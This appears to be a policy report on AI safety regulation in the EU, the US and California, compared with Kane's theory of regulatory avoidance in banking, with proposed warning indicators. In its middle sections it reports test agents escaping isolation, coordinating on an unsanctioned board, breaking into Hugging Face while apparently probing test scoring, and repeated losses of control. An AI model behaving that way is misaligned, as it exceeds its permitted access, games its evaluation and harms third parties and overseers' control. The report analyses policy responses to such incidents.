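The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

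The European Commission had argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were late. It also presented the amendment as part of an effort to simplify digital rules and make Europe more competitive. That second reason resembles a fear of losing business, but it concerned European companies at least as much as American ones.

Frontier developers gained little from the delay because their duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Commission's power to fine them began on schedule the following week. The amendment that postponed part of the Act also added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

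### Washington against state AI laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws by statute. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. Republican lawmakers sought support for similar language again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), three weeks before President Trump acted without Congress.

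President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), put pressure on states over their AI laws, though it could not repeal them. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law. The order also directed two federal commissions to work on rules or statements that might override state law, and White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

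Trump's two main arguments for the order were that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that the United States was in a race with "adversaries" that it could win only if its companies were free of cumbersome regulation. He did not mention companies threatening to move abroad. Governor Newsom called the order a "con" by people trying to enrich themselves (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, 2025).

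Colorado retreated first. Its 2024 AI Act aimed to stop algorithms from discriminating against people in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already been reconsidering the Act, so the lawsuit may have hastened a change that was coming anyway. The Act also addressed discrimination, not catastrophic risk, so its fate is weak evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court.

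With no statute in place, the administration kept pushing to override state AI laws. In March 2026 it sent Congress legislative recommendations, which *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes as nonbinding. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no such authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that by late November federal attempts to override state AI laws had gone on for a year, and none of them was a statute.

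### Voluntary reviews and an order to one company

While it attacked state rules, the administration began to supervise frontier models itself. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq calls this "a notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything that might slow innovation. The order rules out compulsory licensing. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the law firm Morrison Foerster attributes this to concern for American competitiveness.

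Lobbying probably weakened the order. Trump had backed away from an earlier version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The detailed framework that followed in August was secret and voluntary, so developers could decline a review without having to find a loophole. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework who said it excluded open models and did not clearly define which closed models were advanced enough to qualify.

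The administration could also be much stricter than any state. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models through a letter requiring export licences, which prompted Austria's invitation to the company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as unprecedented for AI models. Two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted organisations use one of the models again (Reddie, 2026). Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this improvised oversight was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). Some of the people who had paid for deregulation now wanted formal rules because those would at least be predictable.

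### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, agents running on them reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face raised the alarm. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes.

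None of this triggered SB 53's reporting rules, as Constantin noted, and OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. California wrote the law for catastrophes, and this incident was serious but well short of one. The rules probably didn't apply because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, state frontier laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, with a separate category for models that deceive their developers. Agents that steal data from another company without hurting anyone can fall outside both.

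The new federal framework would not have helped either. Axios reported in September that its final version had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release.

California then sued OpenAI under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and its public nuisance law, which lets officials stop conduct that endangers the community. Neither law depends on how much computation a model used or whether its developer had released it.

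Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment with too little supervision. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring, and that it broke its own policies. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details. No court has tested these claims yet.

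OpenAI's commitment to stay in California did not protect it from the lawsuit, so fear of losing the company cannot have been decisive in this case.

The FTC also used an old law, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC had cited the same law in July as a reason to set aside state AI rules.

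### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get round a developer's internal controls. In September it backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on auditor standards, and called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

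OpenAI's proposal addresses the kind of attack that had just embarrassed the company. After that attack, OpenAI would have had to monitor its training runs anyway, so a law requiring every developer to do so would cost it little and might cost its competitors more. American banks had a similar interest in the 1980s, when they wanted Japanese banks to hold as much capital as they did. But a company can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, and SB 53 did have the gap that OpenAI identified.

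In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order giving a working group two months to suggest ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reported that Anthropic responded on 15 October with a stricter plan than OpenAI's. Under this plan, independent evaluators would report dangers to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to pause the release, internal use or further development of a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay for them through a state fund so that no auditor depended on the company it was checking. Large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months.

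OpenAI's letter of 20 October supported in-house auditors and controls for shutting models down, but not court orders to block models. The two companies therefore disagreed about the one measure that could halt their work rather than require them to disclose it, as SB 53 does. For such an order to work, California would have to be able to enforce it quickly against a company that might have data centres in several states and countries.

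### Congress moves towards a federal rule

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have copied much of SB 53 into federal law and added audits every six months by licensed outside organisations. It would also have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use the finished products. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it might have covered the Hugging Face attack. However, the definition left out the deception that states want developers to report.

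In July, the two sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It would still bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, supporters such as Representative Peters praised it for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork" with one standard. Critics disliked the limits on states, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

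On 19 November Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. A floor would work like the minimum standards that banking regulators agreed in Basel. Without one, states could not go beyond the federal law, and California could not close the gap in SB 53 until Congress acted. Even with a floor, someone would have to decide which of two different laws is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but a broad definition of an incident is harder to compare with a narrow one that includes deception.

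Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, including the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text by mid-September. A law that only weakens state rules is less likely because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

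### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that governments have been giving up safeguards for an advantage they will not get. Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to Abiri, it assumes that deregulating gives a country a lasting lead, that safety rules slow its companies down considerably, and that the lead makes the country safer than the rules would have.

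Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that studies of environmental regulation have generally found small effects on competitiveness. On the third, he warns that governments that weaken oversight to get ahead would leave every country more exposed: propaganda and cyberattacks would become easier in the near term, then the means to make biological weapons would spread, and eventually countries would be pushed to deploy systems they cannot control.

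Some critics make a serious case that strict rules would cause the United States to lose its lead. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and delays do matter in a field that moves so fast. If models' ability on some measure doubled every six months, a developer that a rule held back for three months would trail an otherwise equal rival by about 29% on that measure, and one held back for a month would trail by about 11%. If models also help to build their successors, a small lead could grow instead of fading. On this view, the leading country decides how carefully the most dangerous systems are built, so a cautious country that falls behind loses that choice.

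The reply is strongest against rules that stop work, such as long licensing procedures or the court orders that Anthropic proposed, and weak against SB 53, because that law requires developers to publish and report information but doesn't make them delay their work.

Abiri's case has weaknesses too. Two models' scores also converge when both approach the maximum on a test, so the shrinking gap may exaggerate how quickly China caught up. Most of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns pollution, and factories installing filters don't face the time pressure of AI developers, for whom a few months matter. If dangerous abilities do spread within months, strict rules in one country will delay the danger only briefly unless other countries adopt them. He argues more convincingly that nobody has shown that giving up modest safety rules produces a lasting lead.

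His account predates the events of 2026 and only partly fits them. Talk of an AI race shaped Trump's orders, but states still passed stricter laws, and Republicans in Congress still negotiated over audits and a power to block models.

### Is this a reaction cycle?

Few government actions on AI so far fit Kane's dialectic, in which a firm's avoidance of one rule leads regulators to write another. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before anyone could avoid it. OpenAI is not known to have arranged its tests to escape SB 53, and developers were testing unreleased models long before the law existed. An accident exposed the gap in SB 53, and the company responsible then asked the state to close it. Trump's order was a federal action against the states. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before companies had a chance to look for ways around them.

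Some of what has happened matches Kane's description. Companies lobbied against SB 1047 and SB 53, xAI sued Colorado, and technology executives appear to have weakened the June order. Regulators also tightened rules mainly after something had gone wrong. The closest match to a full round of the cycle he described is the extension of American chip controls to remote access, but those controls are meant to hold back a rival, not to make developers test their models.

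So far, politics and one large accident have driven the sequence of safety rules. It is too early to conclude that AI is immune to Kane's cycle, because by December 2026 SB 53 had been in force for only 11 months and the Commission had had the power to fine model providers for only four months. Court-ordered pauses or a power to block releases would also give developers more reason to look for a way around the rules.

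## Where does AI differ from banking?

Frontier developers find it harder than banks to move most of their business, and they usually gain less by avoiding rules. But their regulators are in a weaker position than bank supervisors, because the technology changes faster, there have been few failures to learn from, and there is no agreed way to measure the danger. Avoidance is therefore less likely in AI than in banking, but a gap in the rules could do more harm before a regulator closes it.

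### Moving a model

A bank can rebook a deposit in London within a day, while an AI developer may need two years to build a large data centre abroad. The developer is therefore less likely to move in response to a rule on training.

A finished model is much easier to move. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer them in about 11 minutes. A developer with data centres in two countries could finish training a model in one and run it under the other's law the same day.

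Copying a model abroad does not help a company escape market-access rules, but it could help it avoid limits on internal deployment. Anthropic has proposed that courts should be able to pause a model's internal use. If a Californian court did this and its order covered only computers in the state, the developer could lawfully run a copy elsewhere, provided it had enough chips there. If the order covered the company's conduct everywhere, using the copy would be evasion, and the court could punish managers who had stayed in California.

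Some mistakes with AI are also permanent because models can be copied. In 2010, American regulators made banks count conduit assets again, but no regulator can recall a model's files once a developer has published them or a thief has taken them.

### A handful of developers

Banking supervisors oversee thousands of firms, and the largest are very complex. In early 2012 the fifty largest American bank holding companies had more than 19,000 subsidiaries, including 3,391 at JPMorgan Chase. Kane suspected that one purpose of this complexity was to make supervision harder.

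Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator can question each of them directly, as the European Commission has begun to do, and is more likely to notice a new manoeuvre than a banking regulator would be. A loophole is also less likely to be used by so many firms that officials hesitate to close it, which Kane calls a squatter's right.

A frontier AI developer matters more to the place where it is based than a typical bank does. A state can lose one small bank with little effect on its economy, while OpenAI's departure would be national news. A few developers can also agree on a lobbying position more easily than thousands of banks can. Their small number therefore makes them less likely to avoid rules unnoticed, but it makes their threats to leave more powerful.

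The number of companies able to build models as capable as today's may not stay small. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability fourfold each year, roughly the pace that *Certified Safe* reported, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $16 million in three years. Many more companies could then build such a model, and the regulator would have to find them before it could supervise them.

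### Who bears the losses?

Kane's explanation of why banks avoid capital rules depends on a public guarantee, which he calls a "taxpayer put". A put is a contract that lets its holder sell something at a fixed price even after its value has fallen. Similarly, a bank that expects a rescue can pass its worst losses to taxpayers.

Suppose a bank with $100 of assets makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $10, so the bet earns nothing on average. Taxpayers repay the bank's lenders if its assets no longer cover its debts.

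| Owners' money at the start | Owners' money if the bet wins | Owners' money if it loses | Taxpayers' loss if it loses | Owners' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $8 | $18 | $0 | $2 | $1 |
| $4 | $14 | $0 | $6 | $3 |

A bank's owners gain more from a worthless bet when they have less of their own money at stake. Avoiding a capital requirement therefore saves the bank money and increases its subsidy. Kane adds that the put is worth more to a bank with riskier assets or less stable funding, and that size, complexity and political influence make a rescue more likely.

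AI developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance. The closest parallel is that when a developer causes more harm than it can pay for, its owners lose at most what the company is worth and the victims bear the rest. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is at most $200 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would be worth its cost to society but not to the owners. SB 53 does little to change that calculation, since it creates no new liability for harm and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

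This gives developers a reason to prefer weak safety rules, though probably a weaker one than banks have. A bank benefits from its guarantee every day, because lenders who expect a rescue accept lower interest. A developer saves only the cost of the safeguards it leaves out, and even a modest accident can drive away customers or bring a lawsuit.

Investors might also come to expect the government to rescue a large developer. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance chips. She soon withdrew the remark, Sam Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. The largest developers have the size and influence that Kane associated with rescues, but a government has less reason to save them than to save a bank. A bank run can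 stop people from making payments within days, whereas a new owner could keep a bankrupt developer's models and data centres running.

### How much changes during a delay?

Bank regulators have often taken years to respond. The Basel Committee agreed on Basel II in 2004, 16 years after its first Accord, and on Basel III six years later. In April 2013, nearly three years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, Kane noted that American agencies had still not settled the rules on derivatives trading or on extra capital for the largest institutions.

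AI can change much more than banking in that time. METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a three-year delay, that would mean ten doublings:

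2^(36 / 3.6) = 2^10 = 1,024

The thousandfold figure depends heavily on the recent rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. The table applies both rates to some of the delays between an act of avoidance and the official response.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
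|---|---|---|
| 4 months (China's order on Manus) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 34 months (the American margin rule for swaps) | 700 times | 29 times |
| 36 months | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 49 months (the American rule on remote access to chips) | 12,500 times | 128 times |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would raise that to roughly 14 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested models on tasks that long, and timing people on them would be almost impossible.

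The doubling rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while one plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The three-year growth compounds ten doublings, so even a 10% longer doubling time would reduce it to about 550 times, and a 10% shorter one would raise it to about 2,200 times.

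Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

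Progress on these tests may also be a poor guide to progress on ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, though newer models came closer than those from a year earlier.

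*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark extrapolation with OpenAI's records of tasks that its staff gave to models. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's records.

The trend could also speed up. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Partly on that basis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, regulators who take three years to respond will face an even larger change.

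These figures do not measure danger, so a thousandfold longer task does not mean a thousandfold greater risk. But with even 35-fold growth, a rule that names a particular test or ability could become obsolete before a regulator revises it, even if no developer tries to avoid it. Duties that do not depend on ability, such as reporting a break-in, should last longer.

This is one reason *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Broad principles are easier to adapt but harder to enforce. They also demand more judgement from regulators, and the paper assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

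### Fewer failures to learn from

Bank supervisors have a lot of experience with bank failures. In the United States alone, 489 insured banks failed between 2008 and 2013. Kane called financial crises "a fact of life" and described a recurring sequence of credit bubble, crisis and recovery. These crises were enormously costly, but economies survived them, and regulators got another chance to improve the rules.

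There has been one large AI incident, the attack on Hugging Face, and several smaller ones. That attack led California and the developers to propose stricter rules, so regulators can learn from incidents well short of a catastrophe. But the worst harm might come without a smaller incident first. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus, or an AI system that people could not shut down, might cause damage that no later rule could repair.

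Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the record is too short to settle the question. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, five years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 45%, with 95% confidence. But the chance changes as developers release new models, so past years are even weaker evidence.

When harm is irreversible, a late response is much more damaging, although developers are no more likely to avoid the rules. Near misses could provide some of the missing experience. A regulator could look for patterns in the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, but only if it received the details.

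### Measuring danger

A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with the required amount and order the bank to raise more. But Kane pointed out that most banks reported capital well above the Basel minimum during the financial crisis, and that risk-weighted ratios did not help predict which banks would need a rescue. Banks could improve their ratios by adjusting their reserves for bad loans or by selling their safest assets. Still, supervisors and banks agreed on what the ratio was supposed to measure.

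AI has no agreed equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Time horizons measure ability at certain tasks, and a model that writes excellent software may or may not be able to help someone make a weapon. The estimates can also be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No bank supervisor would accept a similarly wide estimate of capital, such as 4% to 50% of assets.

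Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that noisy data is only part of the problem with measuring AI ability. Each degree on a thermometer marks the same increase in temperature, but no scale of AI ability has equal steps. Regulators can still rank models or test for a specific dangerous skill, but setting a single limit comparable to the 8% capital requirement for banks is much harder.

Outsiders also depend on AI developers for much of their evidence, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's books. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.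 METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers could not check its reasoning.

The lack of a precise measure of a model's danger hurts regulators more than it helps them. A developer can cite whichever tests favour its model, and an agency that cannot demonstrate a danger will struggle to defend an order in court. But developers also have no precise limit to stop just short of, which removes one opportunity for avoidance.

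### Developers as strategic assets

Governments have long cared where banks do business, but they also see AI developers as a source of military power, which can make it harder for a developer to move abroad. China reversed the sale of Manus even after it had moved to Singapore, and the United States could use export controls to stop a developer from transferring its models abroad. Banks faced less resistance, since many governments let them take risks in foreign subsidiaries that they could not take at home.

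A government that wants to stay ahead of other countries in AI may also loosen the rules for developers at home. President Trump, for example, partly justified his order against state AI laws by citing the race with foreign rivals. If the federal government overrode California's law, developers would escape its duties without paying to move or losing staff, chips or customers, and they would gain little more by moving abroad.

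A government that wants its developers to win will probably be slower to tighten their rules, though security fears can have the opposite effect, as with the June 2026 order to Anthropic. If it also relied on one developer for its defence, it might be unwilling to let that developer fail. The developer would then have something close to the public guarantee that Kane blamed for much of the regulatory avoidance in banking.

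## What warning signs would show a harmful cycle starting?

No one measures most of the signs that AI developers are escaping safety rules. Bank supervisors had a similar problem before 2007, when lending outside the banks more than doubled and no international body tracked the total. They now count it every year, which is a useful model for AI, although the count still misses a lot.

A cycle is harmful only if a company's move lets it escape a rule that protected people, and the authorities either fail to respond or loosen their own rules to compete.

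### How supervisors track lending outside banks

After the financial crisis, the G20 governments asked what official statistics had missed. The IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, responded with *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009). The report pointed to off-balance-sheet vehicles, complex contracts and links between banks in different countries. Some useful figures had existed but were published too late. In 2011 the FSB warned that stricter bank rules would give firms more reason to shift business to less regulated lenders, and it began yearly monitoring.

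The Financial Stability Board's first estimates, in *Shadow Banking* (2011), showed that non-bank lenders' assets had grown from $27 trillion in 2002 to $60 trillion in 2007. The Board drew these figures largely from national accounts, so anyone could have combined much of the evidence earlier.

The FSB asks authorities to look first at all non-bank finance, then narrow to firms whose business suggests regulatory arbitrage or whose lending could cause bank-like trouble, for example because they borrow for days and lend for years. Authorities then examine particular firms and markets in detail. They classify firms by what they do, so a firm that changes its legal form is still counted. The FSB also suggested looking for unusually high earnings, which may mean that a firm is avoiding a cost its rivals bear. Because statistics arrive late and capture new practices poorly, it told supervisors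 to talk to firms and investors as well.

The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) covers 29 jurisdictions with over 90% of world GDP. At the end of 2024, non-bank financial firms held $256.8 trillion, or 51% of all financial assets. Their assets grew 9.4% that year, twice as fast as bank assets. The narrower group of firms that could cause bank-like trouble held $76.3 trillion, up 12.7%.

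Not all of these increases represent business leaving banks. Equity funds grew 22.4%, but rising share prices accounted for over 85% of that growth. Bond funds grew 13%, mostly because investors put in new money, which is better evidence of a shift away from banks.

The count also has a large gap in private credit, meaning loans that non-bank lenders negotiate directly with companies. Authorities found only about $0.5 trillion, while commercial estimates range from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Countries had no standard definition of private credit, and some supplied no figures. Most private credit funds also fall outside the narrower group, because the FSB designed it before these funds became important. *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) reports that rules on sharing data still hamper efforts to address threats in government bond markets.

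### Eight signs for AI

The table applies the same approach to frontier developers. "Not measured" means that there seems to be no public figure.

| Sign | Banking precedent | What to measure | Who could measure it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models just under a threshold | Banks slowed their growth near $10 billion in assets | Share of models at 80–100% of the compute threshold | European Commission | Not measured |
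| A wider gap between internal and released models | Conduits kept loans off banks' books | Time from first internal use to release, and difference in ability | California's Office of Emergency Services, federal testers | Not measured; six months for GPT-4 |
| Less safety testing relative to computation | Conduits were profitable only under lighter capital rules | Testing hours, adjusted for testers' independence and access | Outside auditors | Not measured |
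| Activity in places with little other AI business | Cayman Islands funds and similar firms hold about 2,900 times local GDP | Computing power relative to local staff and customers | Epoch AI, export licensing officials | Ratio not measured; 78% of new computing power was in the US in early 2026 |
| Governments advertising light rules | London left Eurodollars largely unregulated | Binding duties that each government removes per year | Researchers who classify laws | No yearly count |
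| Exit threats timed to votes | American banks warned of losing business to Japanese rivals | Threats per bill, and duties dropped afterwards | Legislative staff, journalists | No full count; at least three episodes involving OpenAI, 2023–2025 |
| Transfers between supervisors | Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision | Duties lost in each transfer | Government auditors | Federal bills would override state laws; none had passed by early December 2026 |
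| Regulators falling behind | The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the firms it supervised | Expert staff and computing budget relative to developers' | Government auditors | Not measured |

### Where false alarms would come from

A cluster of models just below a regulatory threshold could be a sign that developers are limiting computation to avoid the rules. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and 22 more that were probably below it but might not be. Nine of the 33 had estimates between one and two times the threshold. These figures show no sign of developers keeping below the threshold, but the models came out before the AI Act's duties applied. The estimates are also too rough to show whether models cluster just below it. Where developers published too little, Epoch AI inferred computation from test scores, a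 method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 0.9 × 10^25 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 0.4 to 2 × 10^25.

The small number of models also makes avoidance hard to detect. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. If four models would normally fall just below the threshold, chance alone would put eight or more there about 5% of the time, so even a doubling would be weak evidence of avoidance.

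The most likely false alarm would come from a developer that chose a smaller model because it was cheaper to run. Better measurement could also cause a false alarm. In He's simulation, a more precise rule raised the share of firms that appeared to be just inside the limit by about 12 percentage points, while the share that really were rose by only about 4. A regulator that introduced exact reporting could mistake clearer data for a change in behaviour.

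**Internal models.** A longer delay before a model is released is more worrying if the developer is meanwhile using the model widely in its own work, especially to build the next one. The delay alone may mean that the developer is being careful, as Anthropic was when it held back Claude Mythos.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a score for how much damage an internal model could do. The score is the model's training computation multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, both rated from 0 to 1. In an example with invented figures, a model trained with 10^26 operations has autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.01, so its score is 8 × 10^23. If the developer connects the same model to more company systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its score rises 50-fold to 4 × 10^25.

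A model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero on Mehta's measure, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach for highly capable models. A harder problem is that he measures autonomy against the most autonomous system seen so far. If all developers' models became more autonomous at the same pace, their autonomy scores would not change, and the measure would not detect a build-up across the industry.

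**Testing.** Mehta would also count the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, giving less weight to testers who depend on the developer or have limited access. Under his illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by an independent tester count as 200 if the tester can only send the model questions, and as the full 1,000 if the tester has full access to the model's internals. A fall in hours could be a false alarm if automated tests had replaced human ones, so an auditor would need to check whether the new tests find as many problems.

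**Location.** A developer may build in an unlikely place because power there is cheap or quickly available. The move is more suspicious if the developer also transfers ownership of its models there, or starts training there just after a rule at home takes effect. Even extreme figures can mislead. The Cayman Islands accounted for 90.7% of the growth in hedge fund assets in 2024, yet the number of funds there fell. The FSB attributes the increase in assets to changes in what the funds held, notably larger investments in other funds.

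A government that advertises simpler rules may be dropping binding duties, or it may only be removing duplicate paperwork. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records AI rules provision by provision, including any thresholds, whether a rule is advisory and who must monitor compliance. Researchers could repeat the exercise every year to see which binding duties had disappeared, but they would need to add the United States and China, where most computing power is.

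Exit threats are a warning sign, but they can be hard to tell apart from a company's ordinary description of its business. Abiri cites OpenAI's April 2025 response to a British copyright consultation, in which the company observed that companies make strategic decisions about where to train models. That could be a veiled threat or a plain statement of fact. Recording which duties lawmakers dropped after such statements, and whether anyone else had asked them to, matters more than counting the statements.

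Moving oversight to another supervisor can remove duplication without weakening protection. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed copying California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could judge such a plan by listing every duty before and after the transfer. Within the EU, Ahern expects some regulatory sandboxes to attract far more interest than others. A popular sandbox may be lenient or may just have better staff.

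**Budgets.** The time it takes to evaluate a new model would be a better guide than spending alone, because a regulator's budget can fall behind developers' spending without harm if better tools make the regulator more efficient.

### Which signs come early enough?

Exit threats, advertisements for light rules and bills that transfer supervision all appear before anyone has escaped a rule. They are also the easiest signs to misread, because the people behind them may not follow through. A large data centre abroad takes up to two years to build, which gives regulators time to ask what it is for, but a developer can rent existing capacity much faster. Regulators can see clustering below a threshold only after several developers have trained models, and they may not learn about internal use until there is an accident.

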